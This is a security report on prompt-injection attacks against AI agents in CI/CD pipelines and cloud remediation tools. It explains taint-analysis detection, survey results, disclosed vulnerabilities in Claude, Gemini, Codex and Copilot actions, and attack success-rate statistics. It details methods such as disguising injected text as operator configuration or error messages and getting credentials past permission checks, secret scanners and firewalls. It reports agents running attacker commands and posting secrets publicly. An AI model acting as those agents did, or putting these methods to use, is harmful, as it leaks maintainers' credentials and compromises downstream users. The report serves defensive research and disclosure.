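# Attack paths against AI agents in CI/CD pipelines and cloud automation

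## How AI agents work inside build pipelines and cloud operations

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment) pipeline automatically builds, tests, reviews and releases software whenever its code or a related record changes. Traditionally, a pipeline ran the maintainers' scripts the same way every time. Many projects have now added an AI agent, which is a language model with access to tools. The agent reads a proposed change or a bug report and decides how to respond. Cloud operators also use agents to respond to alarms in running systems. These agents read logs and measurements, look for the fault, and propose or carry out a repair.

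These agents hold secret credentials while reading text that strangers can write, and attacks on them exploit that combination.

### One pull request through GitHub Actions

Suppose a stranger wants to fix a bug in an open-source library on the code-hosting site GitHub. They can't write to the library's repository (the store of its code and history), so they make their own copy, called a fork, change a file there, and open a pull request asking the maintainers to merge the change.

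In GitHub, opening a pull request is an event, which means an activity in a repository that starts a workflow. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the jobs to run, and the event that starts it is its trigger. Each job consists of steps, and each step runs either a script or an "action", a packaged piece of automation that someone else may have written. The job executes on a runner, usually a new virtual machine that GitHub creates for the run. Steps in the same job share the machine, so files that one step leaves on the disk are available to the next.

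An early step is normally the checkout, which copies the code onto the runner. When a stranger opens a pull request, that copy can be the project's code with the stranger's change already merged in. The job also receives a repository token, a temporary credential that can read the code, post comments, add labels or write to the repository, depending on the permissions the workflow grants. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found that the standard checkout action wrote this token into a settings file in the working copy, encoded but not encrypted. Workflows can also use secrets, which are passwords and keys that maintainers store with GitHub, to log in to a cloud account, publish a package or pay for a service.

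The trigger determines how much of this authority a stranger's pull request can use. The usual trigger, `pull_request`, runs the workflow file from the pull request itself, which the stranger controls. GitHub therefore makes the token read-only for forks, withholds the other secrets, and applies approval policies to the runs, according to its *Securely using pull_request_target*. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the job the main repository's token and access to its secrets even when the request comes from a fork. GitHub offers it for tasks such as labelling, with some default protections that maintainers can switch off.

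Maintainers who use an AI reviewer have a reason to use the second trigger, because calling a commercial model requires an API key, which is a secret. Isbarov and colleagues had to change the trigger in Google's review workflow from the first kind to the second to test it on pull requests from forks.

Downloading the same packages on every run is slow, so workflows save them in a shared cache for later runs to restore. A later run may belong to a workflow with more privileges than the one that saved the files. Some time after the merge, a release workflow builds the package and publishes it under the project's name, and everyone who installs or updates the library gets that package.

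### Where the agent sits

An agent runs as a step in a workflow file, like any other step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that runs one (Claude Code Action, Codex Action and Gemini CLI Action). The maintainer writes a prompt, and the workflow adds details of the event, such as the pull request's title and description. The agent may inherit the files on the runner, the token's permissions, and any outside credentials that the job holds (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*).

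The example is a simplified version of an issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository. When somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request), the first job puts the issue's title and body into a prompt that asks the agent for suitable labels. A second job runs a script that applies the labels the agent returns. The issue's author can therefore influence both the agent while it works and the script that relies on its output.

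Some AI steps are less capable than this. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 candidate AI-assisted actions and classed 160 as agentic, meaning they could, for example, edit files, run commands or post comments. Another 572 used a language model in a more limited way, typically to return text, and the remaining 301 did not use one. Only 21 of the 1,033 offered an explicit setting for who may trigger the action.

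As for the scale of use, a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referred to Codex's and 1,600 to Gemini CLI's, as Isbarov and colleagues report. These are counts of files. They don't tell us how often the workflows run, or how many of them a stranger can trigger. A newer route is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets developers write the agent's task in ordinary prose and compiles it into a workflow. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, found 4,533 compiled workflow files in 1,528 repositories. They also read a sample of the prose instructions closely. Nearly all of them set out a task and an expected output, but only 9.4% explicitly dealt with hostile text in the material that the agent would read. (The platform may still supply protections that the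 prose leaves out, since the researchers coded only the instructions.)

Some pipeline agents write code as well as review it. A repair bot reads a bug report, failed test or security alert and proposes a code change to fix it, usually as a pull request. Khelifi and colleagues describe three agents in use in the repository of Microsoft's .NET runtime. Every 12 hours, one agent investigates test failures and files issues about them. A second agent reads those issues, attempts repairs, and opens draft pull requests or asks the responsible people for help. A third runs daily, examines the other two agents' results and the maintainers' feedback, and proposes edits to the agents' instructions, which people review before merging. The agents pass information to one another through issues and pull requests.

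Maintainers can also require a person to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as a different way of deploying the agent rather than as a defence. They reason that an approved agent is as exposed as before, and that refusing approval stops the attack only by stopping the service too, which seems right to me.

### One cloud incident through a remediation agent

Running systems produce telemetry, which includes logs (records of individual events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of a request through the system's parts). A remediation agent works from this data. The wider field is called AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations". *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, reduces the agent's work to three stages: an event, usually an alert, activates it; it queries telemetry over several rounds to find the root cause; and it submits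 a solution to a person or to another agent that carries it out.

Microsoft illustrates its Azure SRE Agent with an example (SRE is site reliability engineering, which means keeping services running). At 3:47 a.m., an alerting service reports high memory use on a production system. The agent acknowledges the alert, queries the monitoring data, and finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. It checks for recent deployments and finds none, then retrieves a note from a past incident in which a restart fixed a similar problem. It posts the evidence and proposes a restart, with buttons to approve or deny it. An engineer approves, the agent restarts the service, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent closes the incident.

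The autonomous version is the same except that nobody presses a button. Which version a customer gets depends on settings that Microsoft changed during 2026. In March, new incident response plans started in Review mode, where the agent must ask for approval, and an agent-wide setting capped the autonomy of every plan. That setting was also Review unless someone had changed it. By October, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, new incident response plans started in Autonomous mode, and the agent-wide setting applied only to plans without a mode of their own. Microsoft still recommends Review mode for production incidents, but a customer who accepts the default for a new plan gets Autonomous mode.

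Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls. A new agent has only read access until somebody grants it more. The software blocks deletions and all commands to Azure's store of keys and passwords, whatever the agent's permissions. The agent can run any other Azure command that its permissions allow.

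Amazon's cloud business was more cautious. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on March 31. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, alarms, support tickets and messages from other monitoring products can start an investigation without a person. In one AWS example, the agent traced an alarm about server errors to a recent code change that had overloaded a database, and a diagnosis with suggested fixes appeared in the team's Slack channel in under five minutes. At first, the only changes the agent could make were to open tickets and support cases, and AWS listed this limit among its safeguards against hostile instructions in logs.

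AWS removed that limit on August 25, when its *What's new* announced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default. A customer who turns them on can attach a ready-made AWS permission policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which allows nearly everything except the management of identities, accounts and organisations. The policy sets only an upper limit on what the agent can do. Takayama (2026) tested the feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* and found that every change needed an operator's approval, after which the agent received temporary credentials for that operation alone. AWS also restricts the agent to a list of supported operations. In the test, the agent repaired a network route but failed to repair a firewall rule, because that operation wasn't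 on the list, even though the policy allowed it. In December 2026 AWS announced the general availability of a successor, AWS Ops Agent, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* describe a private preview in which background agents investigate alerts and unusual costs on their own but do not change the customer's systems. An administrator has to turn this feature on, according to Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode*.

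The three vendors thus sit at different points on what *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) calls a ladder of autonomy, which runs from read-only assistants to controllers that continuously make changes and check the results. The survey found fairly strong evidence that language models help with retrieval and diagnosis, but much thinner evidence about safety and reliability at the higher levels of autonomy.

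Auto-scaling, an older kind of automation, works alongside these agents. It adds machines when a measurement such as processor load or queue length rises past a threshold, and removes them when it falls. It needs no language model, but outsiders can influence it by sending traffic, and the customer pays for the extra machines. Remediation agents can also affect it. The first version of AWS's permission policy for directed actions expressly allowed changes to auto-scaling groups.

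### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads as data, so that the model follows them. An attacker can type the instructions to the model directly, but indirect injection matters more here. The attacker writes the instructions into something the model will read later, such as a web page, an issue or a log entry.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the stranger's pull request and the output of every tool as one sequence of text. Markers can indicate where each part came from, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the software enforces. A database, by contrast, can accept a command and its data through separate channels, so that it never executes the data. AWS concludes that a model can't reliably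 separate instructions from data within a single context window (the text it works from at one time), and advises customers to design their systems accordingly.

Telling the model to ignore all requests from outsiders doesn't solve this problem, because a bug report consists largely of requests. "Run the program with an empty file and it crashes" is an instruction, and a repair bot that ignored it would be useless. Isbarov and colleagues note that newer models increasingly resist instructions in the text of pull requests, but not those disguised as the operator's configuration. In telemetry, an attacker may not need to give instructions at all. Pasquini and colleagues used log entries that suggested a false cause and a plausible fix, and left the agent to draw the conclusion. Even a perfect separation of data from instructions wouldn't prevent this attack, because the data themselves are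 false.

AWS asks customers to make sure that connected data sources hold trusted data. This is hard for a public web service, because its logs may record part of what visitors send.

An agent in this position is what security engineers have long called a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them induces to act on their behalf. In the labelling workflow above, the issue's author can't add labels, but their text influences which labels the workflow adds. Wrong labels do little harm, though the harm may be greater when the agent has a token that can write code or a cloud role that can change a network. Cloud platforms have defences against confused deputies. The template for AWS's directed-actions role, for example, includes conditions on who may use the role. Such conditions check identity, so they don't stop hostile text from steering the agent, because the requests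 still come from the right agent with the right credentials.

In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A pipeline agent can easily have all three, since it holds a token and perhaps secrets, reads strangers' pull requests, and posts comments that anyone can see. The public comment is easy to overlook as an outward channel because it stays open even when the runner's other network connections are blocked. A remediation agent can also have all three, since it reads internal telemetry and sends messages.

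The trifecta tests whether an agent can be used to steal data. An agent that cannot send anything out can still approve a bad change or restart the wrong server, which requires only untrusted content and the power to act. Isbarov and colleagues therefore go a little too far in calling the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks.

### Four grades of evidence

Attack paths differ a great deal in how well anyone has established them, so each gets one of four evidence grades:

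- Used by real attackers: someone used the path against a victim who had not agreed to it.
- Shown on a live product: researchers made it work on the actual product or service, even if the repository or cloud account they attacked was their own.
- Shown in a test system: it worked in a simulation, a benchmark or a research prototype.
- Hypothetical: there is an argument that it would work, but no public demonstration of the whole path.

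Isbarov and colleagues measured how much the distinction between the second and third grades matters. They tried 69 attack routes in real GitHub workflows, where 14 succeeded, and compared the outcomes with the predictions of three simulators built to test agents. The best simulator missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. The other two missed all 14. The simulated machines lacked details such as the token that checkout leaves on a real runner, as well as some of the real barriers. Isbarov and colleagues stress that none of the simulators was designed with pipelines in mind. Still, a test system can miss attacks that work on a live product and predict success for attacks that fail.

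A grade records how far someone has demonstrably got with an attack, not how much damage the attack would do. It also depends on what victims and researchers publish, so attackers may have used a low-graded path without anyone reporting it.

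## How outside text reaches privileged actions

When an outsider attacks a pipeline agent through text, the attack usually has five links:

1. The outsider writes text where the project accepts it, such as an issue, a pull request, a comment, a branch name or a commit message.
2. The text enters a model's prompt. Often the workflow copies it there, but an agent may also fetch it with a tool.
3. The text changes what the model does, because the model takes it for an instruction or believes something false in it.
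4. The model calls a tool, or it returns an output that a later step uses.
5. The tool or the later step does something, with the workflow's authority, that the outsider could not have done alone.

The attack fails if the workflow doesn't run for outside users, the model doesn't act on their text, a script rejects an unexpected output, or the token lacks the necessary permission.

Wang and colleagues named this flaw agentic workflow injection. It resembles script injection, an older flaw in which a workflow pastes an outsider's text into a shell command and the shell runs part of it as code. Script injection requires valid code, but ordinary sentences can be enough for agentic workflow injection because the model responds to their meaning. Maintainers therefore can't remove the danger by filtering out special characters.

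The attacker in the study is a stranger or a contributor with few privileges who can open issues, submit pull requests and post comments, but can't change the repository's workflow files, settings, protected branches or secrets. The study also assumes that nobody has compromised GitHub, the runner, the model's provider or a maintainer's account.

### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script

Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns by whether an agent or a script carries out the action. In prompt-to-agent injection, outside text steers an agent into doing damage with its tools. In prompt-to-script injection, outside text influences the model's output, and an ordinary script then acts on it, so the model itself needs no tools.

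The issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, described earlier, contains both patterns. OpenAI's action has a setting that limits which GitHub users can start the agent, but this workflow set it to a wildcard that allows everyone. A labeller that ran only for maintainers would miss the issues that most need sorting. In the prompt-to-agent path, the agent mistakes part of the issue for an instruction and may then use any tools and credentials the job allows it.

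The script in the second job adds whatever labels the agent's final message lists, so the issue's author can influence the labels through this prompt-to-script path even if the agent uses no tools.

The two paths need separate repairs. Taking away the agent's tools would close the prompt-to-agent path but wouldn't change the script. Making the script accept only labels from a fixed list would prevent unexpected values, but the issue's author could still obtain the wrong label from the list. The effect of a wrong label depends on what else in the project relies on it. Some projects use a model's verdict to decide whether an issue may proceed to a more powerful agent, so a false verdict can let through an issue that should have been blocked.

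### Five rules for tracing outside text

Wang and colleagues built an analyser called TaintAWI to find these paths in bulk. It reads workflow files without running them and uses taint analysis, a standard technique that marks data from an untrusted source as "tainted" and tracks everywhere it can go.

In the rules, *u*, *v* and *w* are places in a workflow that hold or use a value, such as an issue's title, a prompt or a command. τ(*u*) = ⊤ means that *u* is tainted, and *u* ⇝ *v* means that data can flow from *u* to *v*. *Src* is the set of places that an outsider can write to. For each use *A* of an AI action, *Prompt*(*A*) is the set of inputs in the model's prompt, and *Output*(*A*) is the set of results the model produces. *Agentic* is the set of actions that give the model tools. *Sink* is the set of sensitive operations later in the workflow, such as editing an issue or pushing code.

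1. Whatever an outsider can write is tainted. If *u* ∈ *Src*, then τ(*u*) = ⊤.
2. Taint follows the data. If τ(*u*) = ⊤ and *u* ⇝ *v*, then τ(*v*) = ⊤.
3. Tainted text in the prompt of a tool-using agent is a prompt-to-agent flaw. If τ(*u*) = ⊤, *u* ∈ *Prompt*(*A*) and *A* ∈ *Agentic*, report prompt-to-agent.
4. Tainted text in any model's prompt taints everything that the model returns. If τ(*u*) = ⊤, *u* ∈ *Prompt*(*A*) and *v* ∈ *Output*(*A*), then τ(*v*) = ⊤.
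5. A tainted output that reaches a sensitive operation is a prompt-to-script flaw. If τ(*v*) = ⊤, *v* ∈ *Output*(*A*), *v* ⇝ *w* and *w* ∈ *Sink*, report prompt-to-script.

In the labelling workflow, rule 1 marks the issue's title and body, and rule 2 carries the mark into the prompt. Rule 3 then produces a prompt-to-agent report, because OpenAI's action gives the model tools. Rule 4 marks the agent's final message, and rule 2 carries that mark from the first job to the second. When the mark reaches the command that adds labels, rule 5 produces a prompt-to-script report.

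Ordinary taint analysis follows copies of data, but a model's answer may repeat none of the words of the issue that shaped it. Rule 4 therefore conservatively assumes that an outsider who can write part of the prompt can influence the whole output. When Wang and colleagues switched the rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of their 496 confirmed cases, and none of the prompt-to-script ones.

A tainted path does no harm if outsiders can't trigger it, so TaintAWI discards paths behind an effective guard, such as a list of permitted users or a check on the author's role in the project. It doesn't count a wildcard or a prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions as a guard. Guards blocked the tainted paths in about two in five of the 881 workflows that had them.

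### What the survey found

Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories that used the AI-assisted actions described earlier. TaintAWI flagged 519 of these workflows. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, or 3.7% of those collected, across 440 repositories. Of the confirmed cases, 153 had already been reported publicly but not fixed, and 343 were new.

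Outside text usually entered by the simplest route, the title or body of an issue, which was a source in 86.5% of the confirmed cases. Pull-request text was a source in 10.1%, comments or reviews in 4.8%, and branch or commit data in 3.6%. Some cases had more than one source. In 78.8% of cases the path led to a change on GitHub, such as a label, a comment or an edit. It led to a shell command or another tool in 61.9%, to a file write in 16.3%, and to an outward network connection in 0.8%. A public comment can also carry data out, so the figure for network connections doesn't cover every way data could leak.

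Prompt-to-script flaws appeared in 84.5% of the confirmed cases and prompt-to-agent flaws in 20.8%, with 26 workflows containing both. These proportions are largely due to GitHub's AI Inference action, which accounted for 393 of the 496 cases (79.2%). The action sends a prompt to a model and returns the text without giving the model any tools, so Rule 3 cannot apply to it. The number of cases with only a prompt-to-script flaw is also 393, so about four fifths of what the study calls agentic workflow injection involved no tool-using agent. Restricting an agent's tools would not have protected those projects.

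Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that used each action shows how unevenly the flaw is spread:

| Action | Gives the model tools | Can restrict callers | Workflows | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | No | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI Action | Yes | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Claude Code Base Action | Yes | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Codex Action | Yes | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
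| Claude Code Action | Yes | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two actions that can restrict their callers have the lowest shares. That feature is probably only part of the explanation, because people also choose different actions for different jobs. A workflow that summarises every new issue has to accept text from strangers, while a coding agent may take requests only from maintainers.

Copying explains part of the concentration. GitHub publishes starter workflows for others to adopt, and one of them asked a model to summarise each new issue and then posted the summary as a comment. The original version pasted the summary directly into a shell command, which allowed script injection. An outsider could write an issue that led the model to include the wrong punctuation in its summary. That punctuation could end the intended text early, and the shell would run the rest as code on a machine that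 held a token with permission to write to issues. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports were copies of the old version.

Checking only part of a model's output can also leave a path open. In an example workflow that Google published for Gemini CLI, a model read a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each. The workflow's script validated the labels but didn't check that the numbers belonged to the batch, so text in one issue could cause the script to relabel another. Google fixed this after the researchers reported it. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or something close to it.

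### What "exploitable" means in these numbers

Wang and colleagues counted a case as exploitable when their manual review confirmed that outside text could reach the sensitive point and that no effective guard kept strangers out. They report no live attacks on the workflows, and they assume in their rules that the model will comply. They acknowledge that a confirmed path may be hard to use, for example because a secret is missing, the workflow's runs fail or the repository has a policy that isn't visible in the files. Under this report's evidence grades, each of the 496 cases is hypothetical until someone demonstrates it.

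Maintainers have confirmed only a small part of the 343 new cases. The researchers prioritized 187 cases in repositories that had at least one star (a GitHub user's bookmark) or at least one successful workflow run. The other 156 presumably had neither, and many of those are probably abandoned or experimental. Of the 187 cases, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers asked for one without giving details. They formally reported the other 85. They received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. OpenAI acknowledged the report about its labeller.

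The count is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that four other scanners raised but TaintAWI did not, and found 13 real flaws. One of those scanners alone raised about 2,000 such alerts, so TaintAWI may have missed dozens of flaws or more. The collection relied on references to known actions, so it would omit workflows that start an agent only from the command line.

Rule 1 has a subtler gap. The researchers advise maintainers to pass the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps an outsider's words out of the maintainers' own instructions, which may help, but the words still reach the model. Because an outsider doesn't write the issue's number, TaintAWI could stop counting the workflow while it remained open to attack.

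*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack, more than eight times as many. The total evidently depends heavily on which workflows a study covers and what it counts as a flaw.

Attackers try these paths in practice. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. Two asked the Codex issue labeller's agent to run commands, which is the prompt-to-agent pattern. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, which resembles prompt-to-script. Nine named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the workflow file first. The search could not show whether any of the attacks worked. Some may have been security researchers'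 probes, as six tried to send data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran.

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline against five models with imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model, complied with eight, and the other four models complied with none. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a model can forge a verdict by giving the kind of answer it was going to give anyway, whereas it has to do something out of place to steal secrets.

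### Why partial resistance may not be enough

Each model in that replay had one chance to fail at each attack. An outsider can open many issues, and a small chance of success per try adds up. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

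1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance. If training makes the model ten times as resistant, so that *p* = 0.1%, the attacker needs 693. That is a real improvement, but an attacker can use a script to open issues. An attacker who doesn't care which project is compromised can also open one issue in each of many projects, where a single odd bug report attracts little notice.

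The best public estimates of *p* come from competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 2.5% in coding tasks. Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to target, so an attacker with less information might do worse. However, most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to hide the attack, which an attacker who acts quickly might not need.

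The formula's weak point is its assumption that tries succeed or fail independently. When the chance of success varies between targets, using the average *p* overestimates the chance that repeated tries against one target will succeed. Suppose that half of all projects are immune to an attacker's methods and each try against the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average *p* is still 1%, but 100 tries against a randomly chosen project have about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 63%, because every try against an immune project fails.

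Published tests show the effect. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for one and 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older figures from the security firm Gray Swan for one, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column below shows the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

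| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

(The measured 63% in the last row matches the worked example only by coincidence, since *p* is nearly five times as high.) In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker a good deal, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues shows the same pattern. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their attempts evenly, roughly 30 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did.

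Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that favours the attacker, because attackers learn from what works. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker may need hundreds of tries to find a text that works, but that text then has about a one in two chance of working on the next try. Successful attacks also carry over between models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

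An attacker can copy a public repository, including its workflow file, and try different texts on the copy until one works, without the maintainers seeing. Microsoft (2026) believes one actor was doing this. The victim may then see only one attempt, so a limit on how many issues a stranger may open would not stop the attack.

The value of *p* also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, or 1.5% for 200 attempts. That bound applies only to attackers like those in the test. Willison (2026) makes this point about a larger trial, in which 6,000 failed attempts did not guarantee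 safety against a more sophisticated attacker.

Models have nevertheless improved quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that in mid-2025, ten queries were enough to break most models in nearly every behaviour tested. By July 2026, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2% of the time, and Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of the same kind. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Projects also don't always run the most resistant model. Sorting every new issue is a high-volume task that favours small, cheap models, and Luna, the only one of the five models to fail in Nakibly and Babo's replay, was the smallest and fastest.

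## Instructions hidden in issues, pull requests and comments

In the most direct attack on a pipeline agent, an outsider writes instructions in an issue, pull request or comment, a trigger starts the agent, and the agent publishes a secret or changes something it shouldn't. Between December 2025 and July 2026, security researchers published five sets of findings that showed this attack working on live products and explained why it works. Criminals have also used it, most notably against the coding tool Cline in February 2026, so the attack path as a whole has the highest evidence grade, "used by real attackers".

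### Secrets posted in public replies

The security company Aikido publicised the pattern in December 2025. Its main example, which Daelman describes in *PromptPwnd*, was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. A workflow there used a Gemini model to sort new issues and put each issue's title and body into the prompt. Google's maintainers had passed this text through environment variables (named values that a program can read), which prevents script injection, but the text still reached the model.

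The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and a repository token that could write to code, issues and pull requests. Its tools could only print text and view, edit and comment on issues, but anyone can read a public issue, so the agent could expose credentials by editing one. Using a private copy of the repository and test credentials, Aikido submitted an issue containing text disguised as extra instructions from the operator. The agent replaced the issue's body with two of its credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

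Aikido found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. In some of their workflows, only a collaborator could start the agent, while in others anyone who could file an issue could.

Daelman also looked at the settings that expose other vendors' actions. If a maintainer lets everyone start the Claude Code Action, an attacker can "almost always" obtain a privileged repository token, even when Claude fetches the outsider's text with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. This is evidence against relying on Wang and colleagues' advice to pass the agent only an issue's number. OpenAI's Codex Action was harder to expose because a maintainer had to change two safe defaults rather than one. GitHub's AI Inference action has an optional setting that connects the model to GitHub with a privileged token.

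In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that the same method worked against agents from three vendors. Guan called it "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. The attacker needs no such server, because GitHub carries the instructions in and the stolen data out. The paper of the same name by Fendley and colleagues comes from an overlapping group. The details below come from Guan's account, as reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

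| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, as a "security finding" | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue, and comments | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | An invisible part of an issue | A file in the agent's pull request | $500 |

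Anthropic's reviewer was vulnerable because it didn't limit the agent's tools and gave the agent everything in the job's environment, including the API key and the repository token. A program that reads a code change and comments on it doesn't obviously need to run shell commands. A stranger could use this attack only where the maintainers had chosen a trigger that gives pull requests from forks access to secrets, such as `pull_request_target`. The Gemini attack doesn't have this restriction, because a workflow that responds to an issue runs in the main repository with whatever secrets the maintainers gave it.

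The Copilot attack required someone to assign the issue to the agent. GitHub's text format allows hidden comments, which the agent receives but the web page doesn't display, so the person who assigned the issue saw only an innocent request. GitHub had put three runtime safeguards around the agent (a filter on its environment, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall), but Guan got the credentials past all of them.

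Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It blocked one command that Guan had used, added warnings to the documentation, and said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands could read the same data, and recommended a short list of permitted tools instead of a growing list of forbidden ones. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan provided evidence from the product's code, then called the problem an architectural limitation. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub's March security roadmap includes more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections from Actions.

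### A permission check that strangers could pass

By default, the Claude Code Action runs only for users with write access to the repository, a defence that Guan's targets lacked. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains how an outsider could get past this check. RyotaK, who works for GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic in January 2026 and published it in June.

The check accepted any GitHub App, which is an automated account that a developer registers with GitHub. Anyone can register an app and use it to open an issue in any public repository, even one where the app isn't installed. Anthropic's programmers apparently assumed that an administrator must have installed any app active in a repository. When a comment called Claude by name, the action also checked that the commenter was human. It skipped this second check when a workflow started Claude with a fixed prompt,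 as issue-sorting workflows do.

To influence the model once past the check, RyotaK made the issue's text resemble an error message. Claude responded as if it had failed to read the issue, and in trying to recover, it ran commands RyotaK had chosen. It then wrote the contents of its environment into the issue.

The most valuable items there were the credentials the job could use to prove its identity to outside services, ahead of the API key and the repository token. The action normally sends that proof to Anthropic's server and receives a token for the Claude GitHub App in return. By default, this token can write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An attacker with the credentials could make the same exchange.

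Anthropic's default workflow file gave the job read access to the code, but it also let the job request proof of its identity, which was enough to obtain the more powerful token. A maintainer who checked only the permissions for code, issues and pull requests would have wrongly concluded that a hijacked agent couldn't change anything.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker could have altered the action there, and the change would have spread to the projects that depend on it. RyotaK made a test commit to show that the flaw gave write access.

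RyotaK found a second problem that didn't involve apps. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects copied, let anyone start the agent and gave it a token that could edit issues. An attacker who stole this token could wait until a trusted person started a second workflow by asking Claude for help in an issue, then change the issue before Claude read it. Claude would treat the new text as the trusted person's request, and would have access to the second workflow's more powerful token.

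Anthropic fixed the check on apps four days after the report. The other problems went through several rounds of repairs and new bypasses between February and April. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger, no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, and removes secrets from the environment of the commands that Claude runs. Anthropic rated the flaws' severity at 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises maintainers not to let strangers start the action, even if it has few permissions.

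A later finding by Microsoft supports that advice. Anthropic had removed secrets for shell commands but not for Claude's file-reading tool, which ran inside the main process, where the secrets remained. Microsoft reported this on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files six days later.

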